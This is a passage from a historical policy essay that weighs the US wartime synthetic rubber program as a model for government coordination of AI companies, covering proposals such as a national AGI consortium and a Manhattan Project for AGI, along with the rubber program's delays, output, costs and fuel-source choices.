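Pham's second model is Sematech, which fourteen American semiconductor companies formed in the 1980s to catch up with Japan. The companies and the Defense Department each paid half of its $200 million annual budget. The companies set the research agenda, but Sematech could not sell semiconductors, so they kept competing with one another.

Pham uses these examples to design a National AGI Consortium with a federal charter and a board on which private companies hold the majority. It would get data centers connected to power, give its members access to computing at the national laboratories, and pay for research that no single company has enough reason to fund, such as methods for evaluating AI systems and understanding how they work. Members would match the federal money, which would arrive only as the work reached agreed milestones. The consortium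 could not develop AGI products, and Congress would have to renew it every five years.

Pham thinks private companies cannot do this alone because the obstacles lie outside any one company's control. Data centers in some places wait up to seven years to connect to the electricity grid, and the world may need $5.2 trillion of AI data center infrastructure by 2030. He says the government can shorten those waits, carry some of the risk and promise to buy the results without choosing which company wins.

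Pham's consortium is still a looser arrangement than the rubber program. The Big Four licensed their Buna S patents to one another and made the same product with the same recipe. Pham's members would share research on safety and standards but keep private the methods that make their models better than their rivals'.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that commercial pressure could push AI companies to race and cut corners on safety, and that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources would reduce the danger. Companies may avoid such cooperation for fear of antitrust suits, so he wants American antitrust policy to make room for it. Rivals already cooperate on a narrower problem. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies share information through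 an industry nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum, about Chinese competitors that extract results from American models to improve their own.

Together, these pieces make a reasonable case. AI companies already have the knowledge and the staff, and they are rivals, as the oil and tire companies were. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls AI development and the atomic bomb project polar opposites, because the federal government initiated and oversaw all the work on the bomb and understood the science. A government that started its own AI project today would have to hire its experts from the companies. If it seized the companies instead, it might acquire their models but lose the people who know how to build the next ones.

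The rubber program suggests a third course: the government would pay for data centers and power plants and lease them on easy terms. In exchange, companies that leased them would accept production targets and license agreed parts of their technology to a common body, perhaps beginning with safety and security methods. The companies would keep running their own laboratories and could still compete for customers. The RFC offered the same arrangement for butadiene plants in 1941.

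The state could also direct AI companies toward a goal other than AGI. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) proposes that the White House get each leading AI developer to devote at least 75 percent of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public, and that it direct the Genesis Mission toward curing cancer before President Trump's term ends. The column cites an estimate that developers now devote less than 40 percent to use of any kind. The companies would keep their models while the state influenced how they used them, much as the War Production Board set rubber targets for companies it did not own. But the column also calls the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "dubious", so it presumably would not support the pooling that was central to the rubber program.

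### A central project run by the state

Aschenbrenner expects something much more like the Manhattan Project. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would transform military power so quickly that a lead of a few months could be decisive. So he considers it absurd that a government would leave its development to startups.

The first is control. He argues that if superintelligence is a weapon, chief executives whom nobody elected would command it. Elected governments control armies through laws, courts and a chain of command that have lasted for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies failed their first test.

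Aschenbrenner also thinks that no private company can defend itself against a determined foreign intelligence service. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and a spy who copies them has the whole model. Protecting them would require background checks, constant monitoring, work in guarded rooms, and eventually physical defense of the data centers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a similar finding by RAND, a research organization, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a motivated state from stealing weights. Aschenbrenner thinks the security argument is nearly enough by itself, since a lead in AI is of little use if a rival can steal it.

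Aschenbrenner argues that companies in a race have reason to keep going when they should stop. A country with a lead might want to give up some of it to solve a safety problem, which would require the leading companies to act together. He doubts that ordinary regulation could cope with a situation he compares to fighting a war, in which officials might have to decide on ambiguous evidence whether to delay a training run by three months, while reports arrived that China had stolen the latest model.

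The project Aschenbrenner predicts for 2027 or 2028 need not involve outright nationalization. It could resemble the Defense Department's relations with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or be a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the firms that own large data centers. The leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would supply trillions of dollars for chips and power. He says this would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons may never possess a finished one.

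He writes that, unlike in the 1940s, Congress should know about the project, and the Senate should perhaps confirm its leading officials. Companies could develop civilian uses of the technology once the danger had passed, just as Boeing used its experience building bombers to make the 707 airliner.

Aschenbrenner presents most of this as a forecast. He would normally oppose heavy government involvement in technology and is not confident that a government project would be competent, but he thinks the alternative is worse.

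The best-known official proposal comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve members approved, urges Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This is listed first among the ten recommendations that the commissioners considered most important. They defined AGI as a system that is at least as good as people in all areas of thought and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

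Under the recommendation, Congress would authorize and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give a DX rating, the highest priority in the system that governs defense orders, to goods that AI companies need, so that suppliers have to fill those orders first. The recommendation does not mention secrecy, a merger of the companies or government ownership.

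Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, confirmed to Axios (2025) that the commissioners had contracts with AI companies in mind and had left the details to the executive branch. He described the Manhattan Project, the space race and the Apollo program as contracts with industry. Asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government.

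The Commission and Aschenbrenner therefore use the same slogan but have less in common in what they propose. As written, the Commission's proposal for contracts, money and priority for scarce materials is close to what the RFC and the War Production Board did for rubber, but it leaves out the pool. Kwon and Jensen describe it as a centralized, state-led effort, which goes further than the recommendation's own wording. Others use the Manhattan Project to convey scale. Ferguson (2025), writing for Project Syndicate after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, called for a public-private mobilization of that size.

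Rivalry with China is a theme of almost all these proposals. The *AGI Memo* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, counted at least two Chinese national programs openly aiming to reach AGI and none by that name in the United States. The U.S. Genesis Mission came later that year, but Pham regards it as a platform for government science that does not include the companies building the most capable models.

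Kwon and Jensen draw lessons from the atomic bomb project mainly about construction and security. They acknowledge that today's AI rests on widely known mathematics and needs a larger network of firms more than it needs secluded laboratories. They want the Army to help build data centers and energy projects, with short deployments of reservists if necessary, and to form teams of counterintelligence agents, data scientists and cyber specialists to show companies how foreign spies attack them. Soldiers would guard the work while the companies continued to do the research.

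Some writers want public ownership for reasons that have little to do with a race. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes that the government take over the two companies if they fail financially and turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. It argues that the companies may never earn back what they spend, because leading models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months. Neither proposal depends on secrecy, which would defeat the purpose of democratic control.

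### Rubber as a warning

Others think companies steered the state in the rubber program. Robert Solo, whose criticisms of the contracts appear above, blamed many of the program's faults on the government's lack of technical staff. Much of his study shows how little officials were able to direct the program. The Senate subcommittee that published the study called it a valuable contribution but made clear that the opinions were Solo's own.

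The usual example is the choice between petroleum and alcohol for making butadiene. American Affairs reports that historians disagree about why officials favored petroleum. Some think it looked cheaper on the information then available. Others think the oil industry outwitted a government that had no technical staff, and that officials overlooked a bumper grain crop and the whiskey distilleries that could have turned it into alcohol.

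Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust work, made a harsher accusation in March 1942. He told the Truman committee that Jersey Standard's arrangement with IG Farben had caused the whole rubber shortage. He said the two companies had formed a cartel and used its patents to stop other American firms from making synthetic rubber. His charge concerned the companies' conduct before the main program began, so it is relevant to which companies a government chooses as partners. The company with the most useful technology may also be the one whose private dealings helped cause the emergency, and a government that urgently needs its help is badly placed to punish it.

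Field agrees that the country faced a disaster, but he thinks historians have been too ready to see the synthetic program as the obvious response and have neglected cheaper ones. Conversable Economist (2026) summarizes one of his examples. Ships carried Asian rubber to New York because this was slightly cheaper than landing it in San Francisco and sending it east by rail. The longer voyage meant fewer trips, and so a smaller stockpile when Japan cut off the supply. Field also argues that the expensive program left the United States with a petroleum-based rubber industry, as Jersey Standard had intended.

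Someone applying this warning to AI would expect a coordinated program to favor the companies that are already ahead. Those companies would supply most of the experts, because hardly anyone else has trained a leading model. They would help decide which approach deserved public money, and might design the pool so that newer rivals had to wait for its benefits, as smaller tire makers waited for the Big Four's compounding data in 1942. The program could also leave them owning the market once the emergency ended.

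The historian Adam Tooze makes the part of this argument that concerns AI, though he does not mention rubber, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*, an Arabic-language column in the newspaper Al Bayan. Scientists, soldiers and officials led the bomb project, he writes, but the main actors in AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks and asked for controls on the pace of development, people immediately suspected them of spreading alarm to obtain rules that would protect a fragile monopoly. Tooze also thinks private interests played a part in the nuclear arms race despite state control. The United States spent about $5.5 trillion on it between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, and contractors who received much of that money worked hard to keep Washington on alert.

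Pham considers the danger of companies capturing a public program the most serious objection to his plan. He would reduce it with independent audits, open competition for contracts and Defense Department oversight, though he accepts that no design removes it. A critic in Solo's tradition would probably ask who would read the audits. An auditor can check that a company spent public money on what it promised without knowing whether a rival had a better method.

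### Apollo, Operation Warp Speed and the wartime research office

Several writers reject the nuclear comparison altogether. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. Critics who propose another precedent mostly choose an effort that was carried out openly or that paid companies to compete.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo program to the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. The Manhattan Project was a secret military effort with a single purpose, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced inventions with both civilian and military uses. They think AGI will be useful in countless fields and will not produce a single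 "wonder weapon." They estimate that each program cost about 0.4 percent of the country's output a year, which would be about $100 billion now.

One view is that a country gains most by spreading AI through its economy, and that people will not adopt a technology they distrust. Its proponents cite nuclear power as a warning. By their count it has killed eleven people in the United States in seventy years, yet it lost public support because people associated it with bombs and feared radiation. They argue that a secret military AGI project would invite the same suspicion and draw the country into a contest with China over building power stations and data centers. China builds these quickly, with plans for 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035.

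Chessen and Martell's Apollo-style program would teach people to use AI and help small businesses adopt it, through something like the agricultural extension offices that advise farmers. It would pay for research on approaches that companies neglect, safety work, energy and a national collection of data, including records of how experts solve real problems. It would also include diplomacy with China to avoid a dangerous race. They do not propose pooling the companies' technology or owning their laboratories, so a version of their program could run alongside almost any arrangement with the leading firms.

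Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, argues for a different model in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). In Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, the government backed several vaccines at once and ordered doses before anyone knew which would work, and the companies kept their own technology.

Laye draws on a forecasting exercise by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in which six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered how the government might become involved in advanced AI. They saw advantages in strong public leadership but doubted that large-scale direct management was feasible, because the people with AI expertise work for a few private companies. They also found a serious weakness in those companies' defenses against spies.

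In Laye's account, the state planned and scheduled the bomb and moon programs in detail and seldom bought anything ready-made. He thinks it cannot work that way when private laboratories are already ahead. He therefore wants the government to define the goal, set tests for reaching it, coordinate computing power and protect the laboratories, while paying for a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and startups. His goal is a system that would compress ten years of AI research progress into one, and he was certain that the right coordination could achieve it within a year.

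The wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which the engineer Vannevar Bush ran from 1941, is a less familiar candidate. It contracted with universities and companies for research on weapons, medicine and other subjects, including early work on the atomic bomb. Because no one could promise a discovery, the contracts paid for research effort without requiring a particular result, and officials could change them as the war developed. Where speed mattered, especially in medicine, the office paid rival teams to try different solutions to the same problem.

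The OSRD's patent terms fell between those of the two larger programs. Its usual clause let a contractor keep the patent on its invention and gave the government a free license. A stricter clause, used for atomic work, let the government decide who would own the patent. In an AI version, the government could pay several companies and universities to work separately on the same safety problem and receive a license to whatever they found. The companies would not have to share their most valuable methods beforehand, but the government would have no claim on their existing knowledge, the kind it most needed for rubber.

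### What divides the views

The views differ most over the purpose of coordination. In 1942 everyone wanted more rubber, and officials could count it in long tons. The Commission wants AGI sooner, Felstead wants companies to be able to cooperate on safety without being punished, and Aschenbrenner wants a project that can both win a race and slow down near the end. Because the rubber program succeeded in increasing output, it would be a poor guide for officials who wanted to hold companies back, but a better one if the main problem were getting power plants and data centers built.

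People also disagree about what the government has to offer. Jones could pay for plants that companies would not build at their own risk, and he promised to buy everything the plants made. Leading AI companies raise enormous sums privately, so Pham proposes offering them faster access to the electricity grid, while Aschenbrenner expects them to need protection from spies. If the companies don't need either badly enough, the government would have to use legal compulsion or political pressure instead of inducements.

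Whatever the government offered, it would need officials who could understand what the companies told them. The rubber program lacked such officials. Aschenbrenner calls the competence of a government project perhaps the most important open question. Experts hired from the companies would bring the needed knowledge, but also the interests that Arnold and Tooze distrust.

The models also differ on how much rivalry should survive. Aschenbrenner would merge the leading laboratories, while Warp Speed and the OSRD kept teams working in parallel. The rubber program had companies share technology but left them as competitors. Its record can help answer whether the companies kept inventing under those conditions and who ended up owning the industry. Ownership matters because supporters of nearly all these models assume that the state will step back when the emergency is over.

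## Whether the program was fast and worth its cost

Admirers of the rubber program usually cite its speed and low cost. American Affairs calls it a triumph partly because the government and its contractors built fifty-one plants for about a third of what the atomic bomb cost. Field accepts that the plants eventually made a great deal of rubber, but thinks the government started too late and paid far more than it needed to. The two accounts differ partly because they measure the program's speed from different dates and include different costs.

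### Three years of delay

Frank Howard of Jersey Standard visited the Army and Navy Munitions Board early in January 1939, and on January 12 the head of the company's chemical laboratories described to the board the three synthetic rubbers the company knew best. According to Solo, Howard saw no sign that anyone had planned for the loss of natural rubber. That autumn the company asked the board for a subsidy or a guaranteed buyer. The board offered only a letter of support that might help the company if the Justice Department brought an antitrust case.

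The fall of France in 1940 made the danger seem more real. The new advisory commission on defense formed a committee on synthetic rubber, which heard several proposals in June. The rubber manufacturers' association suggested a capacity of 25,000 tons a year. Jersey Standard replied that so small a program would be worse than nothing, because it would saturate the market for specialty rubbers and drive out the companies whose research the country needed. By July 17 the committee had chosen 100,000 tons. Solo found that it had reached this figure by asking companies how much they would like to build and adding up the answers. The committee raised the plan to 150,000 tons when Firestone and United States Rubber offered another 45,000, and lowered it again when Jersey Standard withdrew an offer to make butyl. Solo did not think this was government at its best, but he thought the country should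 be grateful, because only the companies were proposing anything.

The commission had no money of its own. Edward Stettinius, who ran its materials division, warned Roosevelt on September 12 that plants would take eighteen months to build, and then asked Jesse Jones to pay for them. Jones thought the proposal reckless. He told the commission that the president agreed with him and that the RFC would help only if it took over the whole program. In November he opened a meeting with oil and tire executives by asking what they could do for about $30 million. He later reduced this to $25 million, enough for 40,000 tons a year, and American Affairs reports that no technical analysis supported the number. Solo points out that the committee's 100,000 tons had little more basis, and that it is hard to prove which judgment was wiser given what people knew in 1940.

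The RFC invited construction proposals in December 1940 and had them by January 15, but did nothing with them. Solo suspects that officials no longer felt any urgency because Britain had survived the German air attacks and had not been invaded. On February 26 William Clayton, Jones's deputy, gave Howard a memorandum arguing that the country had enough rubber in sight for three years even if imports stopped at once. At the end of 1940 the Rubber Reserve Company held about 290,000 long tons, less than six months' supply at that year's rate of use. Clayton apparently also counted reclaimed rubber, but Field thinks only the most unrealistic assumptions could have produced a three-year estimate.

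Jones canceled the program that month. In March he offered the four companies pilot plants, each with a capacity of 2,500 tons a year. Each plant had to make only 625 tons a year, only half of it suitable for tires. The companies complained to the Office of Production Management while German armies were advancing through North Africa, Yugoslavia and Greece. One of the office's deputy directors wanted at least 100,000 tons. Its director, William Knudsen, asked Jones on May 9 to build 40,000 tons of capacity at once and to be ready to multiply it. Jones agreed, returning to the program he had chosen six months earlier.

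Jones still had doubts. That May he said synthetic rubber would be "a great waste of money" unless the Far East was cut off, according to Time's *The Die Is Cast* (1942). On the same day Emil Schram, who headed the RFC under him, told Congress that rubber rationing would probably have to start very soon. In September the RFC ordered Jersey Standard to stop engineering work on a butadiene plant at Baton Rouge, Louisiana. Jones later testified that the government had found it could buy butadiene without building the plant, though he did not name a supplier. Jersey Standard continued the design work at its own expense. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, almost three years after Howard's first visit, nobody had started building a butadiene plant.

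Jones also slowed the stockpiling of natural rubber. The Rubber Reserve Company would pay no more than 18.5 cents a pound, and Canada, Australia and South Africa bought rubber that it might otherwise have bought. State Department officials wanted to buy faster. In October 1941 a warehouse fire in Fall River, Massachusetts, destroyed at least 15,000 long tons of rubber, and Jones reportedly said it was a good thing the government had insured it. Four months later, no insurance payment could have replaced the lost rubber. The abstract of a conference paper, *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, presents Jones as an example of what happens when powerful leaders rely too heavily on their own judgment.

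Roosevelt and isolationist senators shared the blame. Roosevelt approved the $25 million but gave the program no further guidance for nearly two years, and the senators objected to expensive preparations for a war that might never come. Field adds that nothing suggests Jones profited from his decisions, and that after Pearl Harbor he worked effectively to carry out a flawed program.

### The targets of 1942

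Jones changed his mind quickly after Pearl Harbor. By late December 1941 he wanted 120,000 tons a year, and the government raised its target almost every month until the spring. He explained to a Senate committee that he had suggested a higher number, the War Production Board had approved it, and he had then suggested another. When senators pressed him about who had chosen the figures, he said he would take the responsibility.

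| Date | Planned capacity (tons a year) |
|---|---|
| July 1940 | 100,000 |
| November 1940 | 40,000 |
| February 1941 | none |
| March 1941 | 10,000 |
| May 1941 | 40,000 |
| December 1941 | 120,000 |
| January 1942 | 400,000 |
| March 1942 | 600,000 |
| April 1942 | 800,000 |
| September 1942 | about 1,100,000 |
| Early 1943 | 850,000 |

Accounts of the 1942 targets seem to conflict because some of these figures cover only GR-S and others cover all synthetic rubber. The 800,000 tons in Time's article included 60,000 of butyl and 40,000 of neoprene, which leaves 700,000 of GR-S, close to the 705,000 that Conant and colleagues found in force in September. Their recommendations raised the total to about 1.1 million tons, but officials had cut it back by early 1943.

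Raising the targets did not immediately get plants built. Time complained in July 1942 that the government had done almost nothing effective for five months after Pearl Harbor. Jones promised companies contracts by letter and then withdrew them by telegram, because officials had not decided how large the program would be or which processes it would use. Construction became more orderly only when officials froze the designs that spring and summer and refused nearly all further changes, so work no longer stopped while experts investigated a new process.

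### How much rubber the plants made

The new program made its first synthetic rubber in May 1942, but the first large butadiene plant opened only in February 1943, so output in 1942 was tiny compared with later years. Output in 1941 was 230 tons according to American Affairs and about 8,000 metric tons according to De Guzman, as mentioned earlier. The smaller figure probably counts only GR-S, and the larger one includes specialty rubbers such as neoprene.

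The most important year was 1943, when the stockpile was shrinking and the new plants were just starting up. Conant and colleagues hoped for 425,000 tons of GR-S and neoprene by the end of that year. Field calls the GR-S part, 400,000 long tons, a promise and reports that the plants delivered less than half of it. The committee had been more cautious, warning that delays of as little as 120 days could cut the total by more than half, and that the country's supplies would run out if it got only 200,000 tons of GR-S.

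The plants delivered less than that, but the rubber did not run out, mainly because demand was lower than expected. According to Field, 139,594 long tons of natural rubber were in stock at the end of the year. The committee had allowed 842,000 long tons for essential uses, including exports to allies, between July 1942 and the end of 1943. Field puts consumption at 394,442 long tons in 1942 and 488,525 in 1943. If Americans used half of the 1942 total after July 1, they used about 686,000 long tons in those eighteen months, 156,000 fewer than the committee had allowed. Nationwide gasoline rationing and a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit, both meant to save tires, presumably accounted for some of the difference.

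Early in 1943 the Rubber Director, William Jeffers, expected production of 254,000 tons of synthetic rubber that year and a year-end reserve of 142,000 tons, according to Time. He overestimated production, but his forecast of the reserve was almost exactly right.

American Affairs, citing the Rubber Reserve Company's report on its wartime work, puts synthetic rubber production in 1944 at 770,000 tons. Americans consumed 710,783 long tons of rubber of all kinds that year, so the synthetic plants alone made more than the country used. For 1945, American Affairs first says that American production passed one million tons, but later says that companies were on track for that annual rate by the end of the war. The later version is more plausible because Field, using Jones's memoir, puts wartime output at about 1.34 million long tons, and subtracting 1943 and 1944 leaves only about 400,000 for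 1945 up to the end of the war.

In 1941, Howard told the Office of Production Management that large-scale output would take twenty-four to thirty months. The government announced its first big target in January 1942, and production caught up with wartime demand twenty-seven to twenty-nine months later, in the second quarter of 1944. The program took about as long as the industry had predicted, which was still remarkable because engineers had little more than small laboratory experiments to work from. The country had already lost three years while officials argued over whether to begin.

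Howard's estimate also gives a rough idea of how much the delay mattered. If the RFC had started the 100,000-ton plan in September 1940, the plants should have reached full capacity between September 1942 and March 1943. They might have added up to 100,000 tons to 1943 output, more than half of what the country actually got, and would have given engineers a year's experience with butadiene before the large plants opened. They would still have fallen far short of the wartime need, since even the committee's largest 1940 plan, for 150,000 tons, was less than a fifth of what the government wanted by April 1942.

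More synthetic rubber did not end the shortage either. The committee's experts had expected natural rubber to make up only 10 percent of finished products, but by the end of the war it made up about 30 percent, and heavy truck and airplane tires had to be made entirely of it. Mixing GR-S also took extra time, and from January to August 1944 a lack of milling machinery limited how much rubber of any kind factories could process. Synthetic rubber piled up unused while the natural stockpile fell to 93,650 long tons at the end of 1944. Field concludes that the program delivered too little synthetic rubber in 1943 and too much in 1944.

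### What the program cost

The two common cost figures for the program differ because only one includes operating costs. Building the fifty-one plants cost about $700 million, roughly a third of the $2 billion spent on the Manhattan Project. But the Manhattan Project's total included operating costs, so Field adds $2 million a day for two years, or $1.46 billion, which brings the rubber program to about $2.16 billion.

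Field's comparison is fairer, but his total is not what the program cost taxpayers, because the government sold the rubber. Early in 1943, buyers paid 36 cents a pound for GR-S. At that price, 1.34 million long tons, or about 3 billion pounds, would have brought in $1.08 billion. The plants could also keep running for years after the war, so counting their whole cost as a war expense exaggerates the cost of wartime rubber. Time reported in 1943 that a worker in a GR-S plant could make sixty tons a year, compared with about one ton for a worker on a very efficient plantation.

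These totals all leave out other costs. The plants needed boilers, pumps, compressors and stainless steel that makers of ships and aviation fuel also wanted. The speed limit and gasoline rationing made it harder for people to get to work, and Field thinks they raised absenteeism. Much of this burden came from losing the plantations, and the country would have had to ration rubber even if it had built the synthetic plants more cheaply. So whether the program was worth its price depends on what else the government could have done before the plantations were lost.

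### Whether a stockpile would have been better

Field's main alternative is buying more natural rubber while ships could still bring it from Asia. The synthetic plants made 1.34 million long tons during the war. At 20 cents a pound, the same weight of natural rubber would have cost $600 million. Field adds $160 million for moving it in and out of warehouses and $20 million for storage, for a total of $780 million. The synthetic program cost $1.38 billion more than that, and the difference is about two-thirds of what the Manhattan Project cost. Natural rubber would also have spared tire makers the extra work of mixing GR-S.

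His prices leave plenty of room for error. Buying on this scale would certainly have raised the price of rubber, but the stockpile would have cost less than the synthetic program at any price below about 66 cents a pound. His handling charge of $120 a ton may even be too high, since it equals twenty years of storage at the rate he uses. A lower charge would strengthen his case.

The quantity is a much bigger problem. Adding 1.34 million long tons to the actual peak stockpile of 634,152 would have made a reserve of almost two million. In 1941, the best year, the country imported about 242,000 long tons more than it consumed, and at that pace the extra rubber would have taken five and a half years to accumulate. To buy it between the founding of the Rubber Reserve Company in June 1940 and Pearl Harbor, the United States would have had to import about 1.9 million long tons a year. Americans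 used 591,000 long tons in 1939, about half the world total, so the whole world used only about 1.2 million that year.

A cartel of producing countries, the International Rubber Regulation Committee, controlled about 98 percent of world output and limited exports to support the price. Jones argued that if he bid higher, growers would hold back rubber and wait for a better price. Field replies that the growers had a lot of unused capacity and feared an American synthetic industry, as Jones told Roosevelt in September 1940, so Jones could have used that fear to get more rubber. This is a good argument for a larger purchase, but Field does not say how much the plantations could have added or how quickly.

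A shortage of American ships was also among the main limits on stockpiling, according to American Affairs. The long route to New York made the shortage worse. According to a 1942 newspaper column that Field cites, the Navy and the Maritime Commission asked in the summer of 1941 to land rubber in San Francisco, but Jones refused to pay for the rail journey. But the shorter route would hardly have doubled imports.

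Shelf life is a smaller problem with stockpiling. Natural rubber keeps for three to five years, so officials could not have filled warehouses in the mid-1930s and left them alone. But tire makers could have used the oldest bales first and replaced them with new imports until the war cut off supply. Rubber that arrived in 1941 would still have been usable in 1944 and possibly in 1945. Officials had no way of knowing that the war would end in 1945, though, and a stockpile, unlike a plant, would eventually have run out.

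Field's second alternative needed even more foresight. In 1930 the Army sent Major Dwight Eisenhower to inspect guayule operations in California, Texas and Mexico. He warned that a war could cut off Asian rubber and proposed subsidizing 400,000 acres, which would have yielded about 71,400 long tons a year. Field calculates that planting from 1935 would have produced about 428,000 long tons by the end of the war, a third of the synthetic output. But rubber prices collapsed in the Depression, and his report was forgotten. Congress did not fund guayule until March 1942, too late for the shrubs to mature before the war ended.

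The government therefore probably could not have built a stockpile large enough to replace the synthetic program entirely unless it had started by 1939, on a scale that nobody proposed. That year the Munitions Board recommended a reserve of 500,000 long tons, and Congress authorized only $100 million over four years for all strategic materials. The case for a moderately larger reserve is much stronger. Another 250,000 long tons, roughly what the country added in 1941, would have cost $112 million at 20 cents a pound and nearly tripled the natural rubber left at the end of 1943. The country would still have needed the synthetic plants, but it could have waited for them in much less danger.

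### Whether rubber delayed the invasion of France

The Allies first planned to invade France across the English Channel in 1943 but did not do so until June 1944. Field argues that a shortage of rubber probably made a successful invasion in 1943 impossible. American rubber consumption rose by about 222,000 long tons between 1943 and 1944, and he treats that increase as the extra amount an invasion would have required. He argues that imports and synthetic output could not have been any higher in 1943, and the stockpile held only 139,594 long tons at the end of that year. Using all of it would still have left the country about 83,000 long tons short.

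Two of his assumptions need correcting, in opposite directions. First, some of the rubber used in 1944 went into civilian tires. Jeffers planned 5 million new tires for 1943 and 30 million for 1944. By Time's figures, a plant making 90,000 tons of rubber a year could supply 16 million tires, so the extra 25 million would have needed about 140,000 tons. If manufacturers met that plan, only about 82,000 tons of the increase remained for the invasion and everything else. Second, the country could not safely have emptied its stockpile. The military thought it needed a working reserve of about 100,000 tons, which left about 40,000 to spare.

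With both corrections, the gap is about 42,000 tons, half Field's figure. The government might have closed a gap of that size by rationing more strictly or sending less rubber to allies. On this evidence, the shortage would have made an invasion in 1943 harder and riskier, but not necessarily impossible. Field lists rubber as one obstacle among several, including a shortage of landing craft. Conversable Economist's summary of his work instead claims that there were too few landing vehicles because there was too little rubber.

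The War Production Board's director of rubber programs took the opposite view in November 1945. He claimed that, on the whole, tire shortages had never kept a vehicle off the road and missing rubber equipment had not held up any military operation. Field doubts this, and the director was judging his own agency's work. But the claim could be literally true even if rubber mattered a great deal, because commanders do not schedule operations they know they cannot equip, so a shortage can change a plan without being recorded as a delay.

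In 1944 the shortage led the Army to take tires off vehicles at bases in the United States and ship them to Europe, and to accept new vehicles without spare tires and sometimes without any tires. In 1945 the War Production Board forecast that the United States would run out of natural rubber in 1946 if it had to invade Japan. This evidence makes the director's claim about vehicles hard to believe. His claim about operations is harder to disprove, because Field argues from national totals and cites no order or planning paper in which a commander gave rubber as a reason for postponing the invasion.

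### What waiting would mean for AI

A government that waited for a crisis before it coordinated AI companies would probably lose time in the same way. After Pearl Harbor, money was no longer the main obstacle to making rubber, and officials raised their targets with a few letters, but engineers still had to design the plants and manufacturers had to make the compressors and valves. Data centers have similar limits, including the long waits for a grid connection that Pham wants his consortium to shorten. Even if a president signed contracts with every leading AI company in a week, more computing power could still take years to arrive.

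The 1941 program shows that some early steps are cheap. For about $25 million, less than 4 percent of the plants' eventual cost, the government settled who would own them and gave companies a form of contract that it could enlarge after Pearl Harbor. It left knowledge sharing until later and signed the butadiene patent agreement only in September 1942. By then it had committed more than $600 million to synthetic rubber and could hardly threaten to withdraw. While either side could still refuse, a government could negotiate with AI companies over which research they would share in an emergency and which officials could see it.

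Acting early was also risky, because in 1940 no American company had made butadiene in large quantities, and a big program might have built dozens of plants around a poor process. AI methods change quickly, so officials who act early could also spend heavily on an approach that researchers soon abandon. Jones was right to hesitate over a large program, but he also refused the small butadiene plants that would have shown which process worked.

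AI also has no obvious equivalent of the rubber stockpile, which supplied the country while engineers finished the plants. The closest may be a lead over foreign rivals, which a country could use up by slowing down to fix a safety problem, as Aschenbrenner suggests. A government without such a lead would have to rely on the agreements and staff it already had.

A government might not recognize an AI emergency in time. Jones said in 1941 that he would pay for expensive plants only in an "extraordinary emergency," but he never specified what would count as one, and he remained doubtful until Japan attacked. The loss of rubber was easy to see once ships stopped arriving. People disagree much more about what an AI emergency would look like, so a government that means to act in one would need to decide beforehand which events would count.

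## Whether the government directed the firms or the firms directed the government

Officials preparing for an emergency have to choose between the methods that companies offer, and in the rubber program the companies nearly always understood those methods better than the officials did. The RFC bargained hard over money. Solo found no complaints about its handling of prices, fees or ownership, and concluded that it must have done that job well. He writes that its bankers left technical decisions to "the boys" in industry. The dispute over whether to make butadiene from petroleum or alcohol is the best test of that policy. Outsiders publicly challenged the companies' choice and forced the government to change it, and the output of 1943 gives a fair idea of which side was right.

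### Why the first program relied on petroleum

Alcohol, which distilleries make from grain or molasses, was the older industrial source of butadiene. Soviet factories had long used it, and supporters of the alcohol route said that factories in Poland and Germany had too. No one had made butadiene from petroleum on anything like the planned scale. Howard of Jersey Standard later recalled that in early 1942 his company was designing its new butadiene process on the slimmest possible laboratory evidence.

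Officials still had reasons to prefer petroleum. According to American Affairs, the Rubber Reserve Company calculated that large petroleum plants would be 50 percent cheaper than plants using grain alcohol, and early in 1942 Jersey Standard announced a new refining process that would cut costs further. Makers of explosives also needed alcohol. The magazine adds that nearly all the industrial alcohol for the war effort came from Cuban molasses, which German submarines could cut off. Solo's figures for 1940 put the molasses share lower, at about 64 percent, with 88 million gallons from molasses, 33 million from petroleum gases and 17 million from grain.

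In January 1942 the government planned 288,000 tons of butadiene capacity, of which 40,000 tons, all at Union Carbide, would use alcohol. By April the target for GR-S was far higher, but the planned capacity using alcohol was still 40,000 tons. Union Carbide was going to make that alcohol from petroleum, so American farmers had no part in the program.

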